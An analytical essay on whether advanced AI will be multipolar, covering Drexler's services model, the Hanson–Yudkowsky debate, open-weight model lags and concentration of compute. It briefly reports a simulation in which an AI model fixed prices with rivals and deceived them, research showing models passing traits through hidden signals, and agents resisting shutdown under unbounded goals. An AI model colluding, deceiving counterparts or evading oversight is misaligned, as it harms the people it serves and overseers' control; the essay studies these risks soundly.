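In his 2023 review, Drexler wrote that because of language models, he thought general agents might be easier to build than he had expected, and that their development seemed likely. But he had hardly changed his mind about whether they were worth building. He still knew of no persuasive argument that powerful unitary agents were more valuable or safer than a well-organised group of task-focused ones, and he attributed the continued interest in them to things like inertia and bragging rights.

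In early 2026, Drexler argued that events were supporting his view. His *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (2026) brings together two years of articles from his newsletter. In it, he writes that systems with many components have become dominant, and that "agentic" workflows organise work around tasks rather than pursue goals of their own. He compares this to the way institutions send spacecraft to the Moon although no single person understands or controls the whole project. With AI, competing models propose plans, people choose among them with advice from other models, and specialised systems carry out limited pieces of the work within a budget.

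A coding agent fits this description fairly well. It receives a task, uses separate tools to write and test the program, and stops when the tests pass. Its weights are usually frozen while it works, as Drexler expected. It fits less well in one respect, which is that Drexler's design has people choose among plans. An agent that works alone on a week-long task makes hundreds of such choices, and a person who reviewed each one would become the slow step in Amdahl's formula. Drexler's design is possible and may well be safer, but Gwern's argument implies that competition will keep pushing people out of these decisions.

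Drexler also argues that AI systems need not want to survive, because developers select them for doing tasks well, whereas evolution selected animals for staying alive. He accepts that a system with a persistent, unbounded goal would have reason to seek resources and resist shutdown, but argues that developers can avoid giving it such a goal. It therefore matters when they would want to give it one anyway, a question that even a sympathetic guide to his work, *how and why to read drexler on ai*, lists as underexplored.

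### Whether a million copies are one AI or many

Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at OpenAI, objected in 2023 to Barnett's count of millions of AIs. He pointed out that writers who predicted a single AI had always expected it to copy itself, and that by "one AI" they meant a set of copies coordinated well enough to behave like one agent. To judge whether a system was one AI, he asked whether its copies shared values and memories, whether they split into factions, and whether the system consisted of separate modules. He thought GPT-4 was one AI by all of these criteria.

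Barnett replied that the copies' values depend partly on the prompt, and that nobody had yet watched large groups of GPT-4 copies work together, so the claim that they wouldn't form factions was speculation. He also argued that general systems can still do modular work, just as an office divides its labour among human assistants who are highly general. Kokotajlo accepted that different prompts produced somewhat different values, but expected developers to put more and more of a model's values into its weights. He said the world would seem more like Drexler's to him if millions of different versions of the biggest models belonged to different companies, and offered to bet that this wouldn't happen.

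Three years later, Kokotajlo seems to have been right that chat services would turn into agents. Barnett's position is now stronger on memory, because two agents that start from the same weights can keep notes about different users and jobs. Whether copies form factions seems to depend mostly on whom they work for. When a buyer and a seller use the same model, the two copies have opposing assignments, though they may share habits that neither user chose.

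*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a market simulated by Microsoft researchers, in which AI agents shopping for customers tended to accept the first offer they received. This made a quick response 10 to 30 times as valuable to a seller as a better product. If a thousand separate buyers share this bias, a seller who discovers it can exploit all of them at once.

Agents built on different models can also work together against everyone else. In *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench*, the company Andon Labs (2026) put several models in charge of competing vending machines in a simulation and told each to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance over a year. Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded its rivals to fix prices, but it also sent competitors to expensive suppliers and kept the good ones to itself. It colluded with its partners or cheated them depending on which was profitable,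 roughly as one would expect of separate firms with the same instructions.

Drexler's reply to the worry that AI components might conspire against their users was to give them adversarial roles, train them differently and restrict their communication. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud and colleagues, 2025) supports using different models. A model with a preference for owls wrote lists of numbers that never mentioned owls, and a second model trained on those lists developed the same preference. The effect disappeared when the two models came from different base models. Copies of one model can apparently pass traits to each other through training data in a form that outsiders can't read.

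Models from different companies are less independent than they look. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues found that when two models on one leaderboard both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they picked wrong answers at random on a question with four options, they would match about 33% of the time.

This weakens Drexler's checks. Suppose two AI reviewers each miss 10% of the flaws in a plan. If their mistakes are independent, 1% of the flaws will get past both. If the second reviewer misses half of the flaws that the first one missed, 5% will get past both, five times as many.

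### Who sets the goal and who can stop the agent

Whether agents in 2026 support or contradict Drexler's account depends largely on where their goals come from and how long those goals last. A coding agent's goal comes from a user and ends with the task, so the agent is a service in his sense, however long the task takes. Andon Labs' vending agents also got their goal from a person, but that goal was to make as much money as possible, and it was limited mainly by the simulation's time limit. A personal agent with standing permission to act falls in between. The user chooses the general purpose once, and the agent then decides which tasks serve it, possibly for years.

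It also matters who can stop the agent. A user can disconnect the accounts that a personal agent relies on, and a developer that sells only access can withdraw the model. If the weights are open, the developer cannot withdraw it, and an agent might keep running for as long as somebody pays for the hardware. Control over the weights is why the number of developers matters more than the number of copies, even when the copies bargain against each other for different customers.

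Drexler expected general agents to be much harder to build than services, and he largely conceded in 2023 that this was wrong. He also claimed that buyers would see no compelling value in self-modifying agents with open-ended goals. That has held so far, but the evidence is weak because nobody sells a reliable agent of this kind. The popularity of Dots and Muse suggests that people will let agents act quite independently in exchange for convenience. If users start giving such agents permanent goals like "grow my savings" and stop checking how they pursue them, there will be demand for the open-ended agents Drexler thought buyers wouldn't want, even if those agents don't modify themselves.

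## How fast capabilities spread between developers

A multipolar world requires several developers with comparable models, so it lasts only as long as the others keep up with the leader. Hanson expected no developer to stay far ahead, because he thought AI designs would converge on a standard and improvements would transfer between systems. Yudkowsky expected different AIs to share very little, so other developers would not benefit much from the leader's advances.

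### Small pieces and close races

In the debate, as Hanson and Yudkowsky later published it, Hanson called a design "lumpy" if its quality depends on a few crucial choices instead of many small ones. He expected lumpy designs to produce bigger gaps between competitors. A simple model shows why. Say that a good AI needs n insights, and each developer independently has an even chance of finding each one. A developer finds n ÷ 2 of them on average, with a standard deviation of √n ÷ 2, so

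relative spread = (√n ÷ 2) ÷ (n ÷ 2) = 1 ÷ √n

The spread between teams is about 32% of the average if progress takes ten insights, so a lucky team can be far ahead, but only about 3% if it takes 1,000. Yudkowsky thought that around ten insights, or perhaps only one or two, separated the AI of the time from human level. Hanson expected a few large insights and a great many small ones.

The model leaves out how one insight can help a team find the next, which mattered a lot to Yudkowsky. If an AI improves its own design, early luck compounds. Hanson replied that he saw no more cumulative advantage in AIs than in human teams that build tools.

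Robin Hanson also argued from history. The first form of life on Earth seems to have eliminated every rival, whereas the gains from farming and industry spread much more evenly. He attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily in the later cases, partly because competitors shared more standards. In 2011 he wrote that most AI successes had come when cheaper hardware let researchers apply old methods more vigorously. In *How Lumpy AI Services?* he still considered a sudden takeoff in one small system unlikely, because innovation is "rarely that lumpy".

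The transformer doesn't fit well with Hanson's point that progress comes in small pieces, because a single paper on this network design changed the field. But the paper came from Google, and OpenAI used the design for GPT-3. A large insight gives its discoverer a long lead only if it can be kept secret, so Hanson's points about leaks and standards have probably mattered more than his point about small pieces. People still disagree about whether later progress came from a few large changes or many small ones. 1a3orn's review of the debate cited Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who described GPT-4 as a hundred little improvements on GPT-3. A commenter thought the main difference was far more compute.

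### Two AIs and an apple

Yudkowsky imagined two AIs that see an apple for the first time. Each forms its own concept of the apple and builds further thoughts on it, so their thoughts are "effectively written in a different language", even if both run the same program. Sharing thoughts is even harder between AIs that run different programs. He pointed out that nobody writing an AI program in 2008 could buy ready-made knowledge and plug it in. A chess programmer could get a database of old games, but the program had to learn from them itself.

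He applied the same reasoning to improvements in an AI's code. A change that makes one AI smarter is hard to sell to an AI with different code, so the improvement and everything it later makes possible stay with the original AI. He made this prediction conditional on competing projects still having completely incompatible architectures when the takeoff came, as they did in 2008.

Hanson rejected the condition. He wrote that new technologies usually start in a wide variety of styles and then settle on one that later seems obvious. Abandoned styles included steam-powered cars and mail sent through pneumatic tubes. He argued that visionaries choose incompatible approaches, but commercial developers try much harder to match standards.

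Hanson's expectation proved correct. Nearly all leading language models are variants of the transformer, as are many image and speech systems, so a better way of training or running transformers helps every developer who learns about it. The premise of Yudkowsky's argument turned out to be wrong, although he had other reasons to expect one system to pull ahead.

### How a discovery travels

Capabilities spread most cheaply through published methods. Even a result released without its method helps other developers decide which approach to fund. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of its "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI kept the training method secret, but competitors knew that such a method existed. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own version of the method, along with the weights of its R1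 model.

Staff who change jobs bring knowledge that isn't in published papers, such as which experiments failed. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. The research firm SemiAnalysis refers to an "exodus" from Meta's AI laboratory to the new French company Mistral in 2023. Mistral released its first major open-weight model in September of that year, seven months after Meta's LLaMA (Lambert, 2026, *Open Language Models*).

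Developers can study, sell and further train another developer's open-weight model, but they usually can't repeat the original training. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A developer with the teacher's weights can see the probability q that the teacher gives to every possible next word, and can train the student's probabilities p to match by reducing

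loss = −Σ q(word) × log p(word)

where the sum covers all possible words. If the teacher gives "doctor" 0.6 and "physician" 0.3, the student learns from one example that both words fit. A customer with ordinary API access may see only the word the teacher picked, and needs many more examples to learn the same thing. But a model's answers are cheap and often include worked solutions that would take human experts a long time to write. The follower also doesn't need to know how the teacher's developer trained it.

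### Whether models share what they know

1a3orn judged that Hanson's prediction about sharing between AI systems held up better, because developers adapt language models to handle pictures and reuse one network's internal representations for many other tasks. They can also average the weights of two fine-tuned versions of the same image generator and get a sensible blend of the two.

Some readers of the review disagreed. One wrote that two language models can't exchange what they have learned in this way. One model can train on the other's text, but only as it would on any other document. Another reader cited research in which averaging weights had worked for language models too. He accepted that the models needed the same starting point and early training, which rules out nearly all pairs of models from different companies. Someone else imagined one model learning a fact X from its training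 text and another learning a fact Y, and doubted that anyone could easily give both facts to both models. A defender of sharing answered that most language models were trained on much the same text, so joining them would add little.

Yudkowsky's side seems right on the narrow question. The preference for owls that spread through lists of numbers is further evidence for this, since it passed only between models with the same base model. Yudkowsky also wrote in 2008 that cheaper computing makes it easier to share the data and let each AI do its own learning, which describes fairly well how developers work now.

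But this wasn't enough to support his conclusion. A follower doesn't have to import the leader's concepts if it can read the leader's papers, hire its staff and train on its model's answers. Hanson was right about these channels, which determine how long a lead lasts.

### From GPT-3 to DeepSeek R1

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. Meta's LLaMA, released in February 2023, was the turning point for open weights. It beat GPT-3 on most standard tests with a much smaller network. Meta meant to give the weights only to approved researchers, but somebody leaked them within about a week.

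OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic and Google took about a year to match it. SemiAnalysis considers Llama 2, released in July 2023, the first open model to approach the frontier. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B a year later, 71 days after the first closed model with the same score, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The next turning point came when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which matched a new kind of model within 130 days, and published its weights.

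| Leading model | Released | Open-weight model at or above its level | Released | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | LLaMA | February 2023 | 33 months |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 16 months |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 4 months |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 2 months |

The table exaggerates the trend. Few companies were trying to give away a rival to GPT-3 before ChatGPT became popular, and Llama 3.1 405B was already well ahead of the original GPT-4 when it was released. Measures that use one method throughout show a less steady trend. *How far behind are open models?*, which used about 110 results from 17 benchmarks, found that the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025.

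### Who is at the frontier

Three American companies lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 166. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in the same publication in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174.

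Meta was close behind OpenAI in the spring, when its Muse Spark scored 155 on Epoch AI's index and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159. Most of the main developers of open-weight models are now Chinese, including Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi), Z.ai (GLM), DeepSeek and Alibaba (Qwen). On 1 September 2026, closed models held the top four places on another index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and open models held the next four, according to Mozilla.

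Raschka calculates that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed frontier, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag is longer in cybersecurity. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier.

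Many companies are within about half a year of the leader, but most are from the United States or China. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, calls the AI world "bipolar" for this reason. It could be multipolar for a customer choosing a supplier, but much less so for a government outside those two countries.

### Why the measured lags differ

Raschka's method measures an open model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached its score. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. By 3 December it had grown to 93 days because no better open model had come out in the 29 days since. If Moonshot took four months to release a successor, and no other open model overtook K3.1 Pro in that time, the lag would grow to about 184 days and average about 124. The lag at release is therefore always shorter than the average lag a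 user experiences.

The time lag also differs from the distance to the top score. Within a week of the Kimi release, Fable 5.2 raised the record. That increased Kimi's distance from the top score but not its time lag, which is measured from the date when a closed model first reached Kimi's score.

The choice of tests matters even more. SemiAnalysis argues that each benchmark is useful only for a certain period, so comparisons based on a fixed set are misleading. In 2023, developers compared models on school mathematics problems and short programming exercises, which are now too easy to separate the leaders from the followers. Newer tests are so hard for old models that they reveal little about past gaps. This may be why two histories of 2024 differ so much. Raschka's figures put an open model 71 days behind in July, but *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses another index from Artificial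 Analysis, shows the widest gap on record, 9.8 months, with DeepSeek V3 in December. It then shows the lag falling to between two and three and a half months by mid-2026.

Some of that fall probably reflects what developers worked on. In the title of its June 2026 post *Prediction*, the cloud company Doubleword predicted that an open model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026. But when Doubleword repeated the analysis on 18 benchmarks, the average lag had stayed flat at just under five months. Open models had cut their lag on coding from 15 months to a month or two, and had fallen moderately further behind on most other tests. On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of three months.

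The measured lag also depends on whether developers can see the test questions. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models lagged by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, either deliberately or because the training text includes the questions. The private figure is probably a better guide to the lag on unfamiliar work, although it is based on only eight benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a similar lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

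### How much capability a lag represents

A lag in months says little until we know how fast the leaders are moving. Epoch AI finds that the top score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. The gap that a lag produces is

gap in points = points per year × lag in months ÷ 12

When capabilities improve by 14 points a year, a three-month lag equals 3.5 points, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. At twice that pace, the same lag equals 7 points, nearly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Followers would then have to halve their lag to keep the gap at 3.5 points. If AI speeds up AI research, the leader's advantage in points could therefore grow even if the lag in months stays constant.

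The gaps Epoch AI measured are already larger than the formula gives. *Open models lag closed models by 4 months*, from May 2026, put the average gap at 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. At 14 points a year, a four-month lag would be only 4.7 points. The difference is probably partly because the top score rises in jumps. For example, Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6, a level that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4, leaving Kimi almost 8 points behind the top.

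Single scores are also uncertain. Kimi K2.6's confidence interval runs from about 148 to 159, which is wider than the gap being measured, so the averages are more reliable than any one comparison.

The length of tasks that agents can finish gives a more concrete picture. Mozilla fitted METR's data and found open models 4.4 months behind. Closed models doubled their task length every 5.5 months, so the ratio between them was

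2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) = 1.74

When a closed model could complete a 12-hour task, an open model would have been able to complete one of about seven hours. With METR's more recent doubling time of 3.6 months, the same lag means the closed model can complete tasks 2.3 times as long, which puts the open model at about five hours. In Mozilla's fit, open models improved faster than closed ones, with a doubling time of 3.9 months, but closed models have recently sped up, which may have removed that advantage.

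A model can matter a great deal even if it trails the best ones. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM-5.3 used security patches that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. The existence of a better closed model doesn't make an unpatched browser safer, and Z.ai can't recall GLM-5.3's weights.

### Stronger models that nobody outside can use

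All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. Raschka and Epoch AI both warn that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and Epoch AI thinks its figure probably understates the true gap for this reason. The correction is

true lag = public lag + leader's holding time − follower's holding time

OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, so it held the model back for at least 117 days. If Anthropic had held back Fable 5.1 for as long, and Moonshot had released Kimi K3.1 Pro as soon as it was ready, the true lag at its release would have been 181 days instead of 64. Developers that are behind also test their models before release, so the correction is usually smaller.

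Some systems stay private for longer. Epoch AI's table from May lists Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician as unreleased and gives it no score. Companies that keep such systems private resemble Hanson's UberTool, although they also sell models that are nearly as good.

The expectation that no developer stays far ahead has held for released models, but outsiders have much weaker evidence about unreleased ones. If the leading laboratories are all holding back models of similar strength, their ranking hardly changes and only their lead over open models grows. Public scores would not show whether one laboratory had privately pulled far ahead of the others. Staff departures and leaks would probably reveal this eventually, but a lead of a few months matters more when progress is fast.

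### Followers that learn from the leader

An open model that gained its capabilities mainly through distillation, or training on another model's outputs, is weaker evidence of a multipolar world than one whose developer could have reached the same level alone. In early 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. Both OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models.

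It is hard to tell from test scores how much a follower has copied. A model trained on another model's answers should do worst on problems those answers didn't cover, which fits the longer lag on private benchmarks. But tuning a model to public tests would produce the same pattern without any copying. R1 is some evidence against pure copying, because OpenAI hid o1's detailed reasoning from customers. DeepSeek also trained an early version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, without worked solutions from another model.

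Suppose distillation does account for half of a follower's progress, and the leader cuts off access when the follower is three months behind. The leader continues to gain 14 points a year, while the follower gains only 7 (the follower's pace is invented). After a year, the gap has grown from 3.5 points to 10.5, and the lag from three months to nine. The follower would still have a capable model, but it would be falling further behind.

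A single leading company would find it hard to stop followers from learning from leading models. If Anthropic stopped selling access to its models, followers could still learn from OpenAI's or Google's, and Anthropic would lose the revenue that pays for its research. Restricting access would work only if all the leading companies did it together, or if one were so far ahead that its rivals' models were poor substitutes.

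Open releases can also stop. Epoch AI lists Muse Spark, Meta's April 2026 model, under API access, even though Meta's LLaMA had done more than any other model to start the open-weight movement. But Mozilla reported in September that a major American laboratory had returned to open weights, and that the US government had considered banning them but decided not to. A follower that loses both channels has to rely on its own researchers and whatever computing power it can get.

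## Who owns the computing power

In his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky roughly estimated that a desktop computer of that year could run a mind about as smart as a human's, and that a desktop from 1996 might be enough. If so, anyone with the right program could build advanced AI, and who owned the hardware would matter very little.

### What the scenarios assumed about hardware

Yudkowsky's estimate followed from his view that intelligence depends mostly on algorithms. He thought the difference between humans and chimpanzees almost certainly came mostly from how their brains work, not from human brains being about four times as big. His view also made a sudden local takeoff more plausible, because an AI that can improve itself with better algorithms alone doesn't have to rent more hardware, steal it or have somebody build it, all of which take time and may attract attention. He couldn't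 rule out a large agency running its project on huge amounts of hardware from the start, but he found that case hard to analyse.

Hanson credited past successes mostly to cheaper hardware, and he expected superintelligences to get their abilities mainly from vast knowledge and computing resources. Events over the next decade matched his expectation. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the neural network boom in 2012, used mostly old ideas, but its designers trained it on graphics chips, which let them make it far bigger than they otherwise could have.

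Yudkowsky's estimate is partly defensible because it concerned the computing power needed to run a mind, not to find the right program, and people do now run small language models on laptops. With the transformer paper, researchers in 2008 could probably have got a long way on the hardware they had. Yudkowsky later attributed the reliance on huge computers to the limits of the researchers, and he may be right about what is possible in principle. But the models that fit on a laptop are much weaker than the leading ones, and nobody has trained a leading model on anything like a desktop. This should have surprised someone who believed Yudkowsky in 2008 much more than someone who believed Hanson.

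Neither *The Age of Em* nor Drexler's report discusses in much detail who would own the hardware. Hanson's wage formula includes a hardware cost, and he expected competition among factories to keep it close to the cost of production. Drexler estimated that a machine performing a million billion operations a second, which cost about $150,000 in 2017, might already exceed the capacity of a human brain. Training would take more computing power, but developers could spread that cost over many copies. One Nvidia H100 now performs about that many operations a second, so he was right that such machines would become cheap. His calculation doesn't cover who could pay for the training.

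In a competitive market, a product sells for little more than it costs to make. Nvidia's gross margin was about 75% in the financial year ending January 2025, so a chip that cost $25 to make would have sold for about $100. To use invented numbers, if an em lawyer's hardware rents for $2 an hour and chips account for half of that, about 75 cents of the lawyer's hourly cost would be the chip designer's margin. Hanson's argument that wages fall to the cost of hardware still holds, but part of what the em economy saves on wages would go to whoever sells the chips.

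Some writers saw before 2020 that hardware would matter this much. In 2018, Tim Hwang argued that the semiconductor supply chain would influence who could develop AI. The same year, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI calculated in *AI and Compute* that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, increasing more than 300,000-fold in total. At more than 11-fold a year, that pace was too fast to last. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts the growth in training compute for the most notable models at 4.1-fold a year since 2010, or a doubling about every six months.

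### Why bigger models mean fewer owners

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's loss, the measure of how badly it predicts the next word, falls along a smooth curve as training compute increases. With a sensible choice of model size and amount of text, the relation was roughly

loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Another 11% cut takes ten times as much compute again. Later researchers recommended a different balance between model size and the amount of training text, but they also found smooth curves. A developer can therefore use small training runs to estimate how well a much larger model will predict text, which makes it easier to justify the expense to investors. The developer can't tell from the curve which new skills the larger model will have.

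Training costs have grown too. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) projects that the cost of the leading training run will rise from $0.5 billion in 2025 to $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028. It projects that the computer cluster for such a run will cost more, rising from $3 billion in 2025 to $20.6 billion in 2028.

Users share the training cost, much as copies do in Hanson's wage formula:

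cost per user = (training cost ÷ number of users) + cost of serving one user

If a model costs $1.1 billion to train, a developer with a million users has to recover $1,100 from each, while a developer with 100 million users has to recover only $11. Serving a user costs both about the same. Abecassis and colleagues infer that the market for leading models tends towards natural monopoly, in which one large supplier can serve everybody more cheaply than several.

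The final training run is only part of the fixed cost. Most of the compute that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). But serving customers took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, and that amount grows with the number of users, so a large developer's advantage is smaller than the formula suggests for training alone. Followers can also spend less. Abecassis and colleagues point to DeepSeek and Mistral, which came fairly close to the leading models on smaller budgets. So far, fixed costs have limited the frontier to a handful of developers rather than one.

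If the trends in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* continue, the leading machine of 2030 will contain two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts of power. Fewer buyers will be able to afford such machines. The share of the world's AI supercomputers owned by universities and governments is already shrinking.

### From lithography machines to models

Making AI chips requires lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the extreme ultraviolet machines used for the most advanced chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Samsung and Intel also have advanced factories, but moving a chip design to another company's factory can take years.

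Chip design is less concentrated. Nvidia supplies over 60% of the world's AI compute, Google and Amazon supply much of the rest, and AMD and Huawei have smaller shares. Google's chips are gaining quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of computing power in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second. One H100-equivalent is the peak computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

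Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. A shortage of this memory can limit even a company that designs its own processors. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that its output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory.

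Most finished chips go to the hyperscalers, the companies with the most data centres. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. All except Meta rent computers to other companies and compete with smaller specialists such as CoreWeave.

More companies compete to develop models. Three American companies lead, and several American and Chinese ones are within about half a year of them. A customer comparing models from ten developers therefore has a real choice, but nearly all ten developers probably depend on chips from the same Taiwanese company, which depends on machines from a Dutch company.

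### How concentrated is it?

Abecassis and colleagues give the United States about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the European Union 5%. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each share and adding the results, which gives 10,000 when one owner has everything. With the rest of the world as a single bloc, the index is

75² + 15² + 5² + 5² = 5,900

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives about 1.7, the number of equal-sized owners that would produce the same figure. Under the 2023 US antitrust guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800. Grouping the small countries differently would barely change the index, because the American share alone contributes 5,625 points.

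These shares are uncertain. The American and Chinese figures come from a survey of known computer clusters in May 2025. In October 2026, Epoch AI used customs records to estimate where chips had gone since 2022, and put 72% in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The index falls only to about 5,600 with these newer shares, counting the remaining 18% as one bloc.

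The index also treats the United States as one owner, although its companies compete with each other. At the end of 2025, the world had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents in total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes about 5 million of them to Google, most of them in chips of its own design. According to Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026), Microsoft had just under 3.5 million, Amazon 2.5 million, Meta 2.25 million and Oracle just over 1 million. In percentage shares, that gives

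25² + 17.5² + 12.5² + 11.25² + 5² ≈ 1,240

Smaller owners would add at most about 140 points to the concentration index if none is bigger than Oracle. The resulting score is similar to that of a market with seven or eight equal owners, which is moderately concentrated. The index would be close to 10,000 for the factories that made the chips. Anyone who quotes a single concentration figure is therefore choosing which layer of the industry and which kind of owner matter most.

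Chinese companies together own just over 5% of the total, less than Google, Microsoft, Amazon or Meta owns alone. This share excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips as the cloud company's. It also excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about 3% of the world's stock.

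Ownership is a particularly poor guide to what the leading developers can use. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware, but they use more compute than most hyperscaler customers could dream of renting. Epoch AI gives these median estimates for December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | Main owner of the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Cloud companies |
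| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Cloud companies |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | SpaceX |

The order at the top is uncertain. Google DeepMind's figure could be between 1 million and 2.5 million, because Google doesn't disclose how it divides its chips among DeepMind, advertising and cloud customers.

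These five developers probably used less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) suggests that the rest went to smaller developers, to people running open-weight models, and to systems for things like recommending videos and advertisements. This is a substantial reserve outside the leading laboratories, but it may shrink quickly. OpenAI has been quadrupling its compute each year while the world's total has tripled. If OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% between them and both keep up that pace, their share after five years will be

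20% × (4 ÷ 3)^5 = 84%

The leading AI developers may not be able to sustain fourfold growth in their computing power. AI companies and their suppliers are already on course to invest close to $1 trillion a year. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers have taken up most of the existing supply, continued fourfold growth would require that investment to more than double every year. An economy growing at ordinary rates couldn't support this for long.

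### Paying for it years in advance

A leading developer now has to commit money far in advance, as Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing show. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company has committed about $895.4 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion a year, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate.

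Anthropic's payments for the next year are less alarming. The Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) puts them at $70 billion, about a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit.

The Chinese business journalist 吕 (2026) reports in *Anthropic更新招股书* that Anthropic expects to spend about half of the total, $447.5 billion, by the end of 2030. About $213.8 billion of the total comes with termination rights or conditions that Anthropic's partners must meet first, such as raising the money, finishing the buildings and getting permits. Anthropic warned investors that capacity could arrive late, shrink or cost more if its partners can't borrow enough.

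The company has a good reason to make such long commitments. It had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, mainly because it bought compute under short contracts, which cost significantly more than its multi-year deals. It plans to replace the short contracts with its own dedicated infrastructure, called Anthropic Direct. A new competitor would have to pay the higher short-term price or persuade somebody to finance years of capacity before it had many customers. Training costs therefore understate how hard it is to enter the market. A small developer can still rent enough compute for a modest model without such financing, which is one reason the industry has many more developers in total than at the frontier.

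### Cutting off a tenant

Renting has been especially useful to Chinese developers. US export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company could use the same chips in a data centre in another country. On 19 November 2026, the United States moved to prevent this. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the aim is to stop companies from using remote access through third countries to get around the restrictions.

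The rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. The agency filed the rule three days before it took effect.

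Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in the Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026). If every new Kimi model arrived 64 days behind the closed frontier, as K3.1 Pro did, the average lag would be about 155 days with releases six months apart and about 247 days with releases a year apart. The true effect would probably be larger, because a developer with less compute would find it harder to come within 64 days of the frontier.

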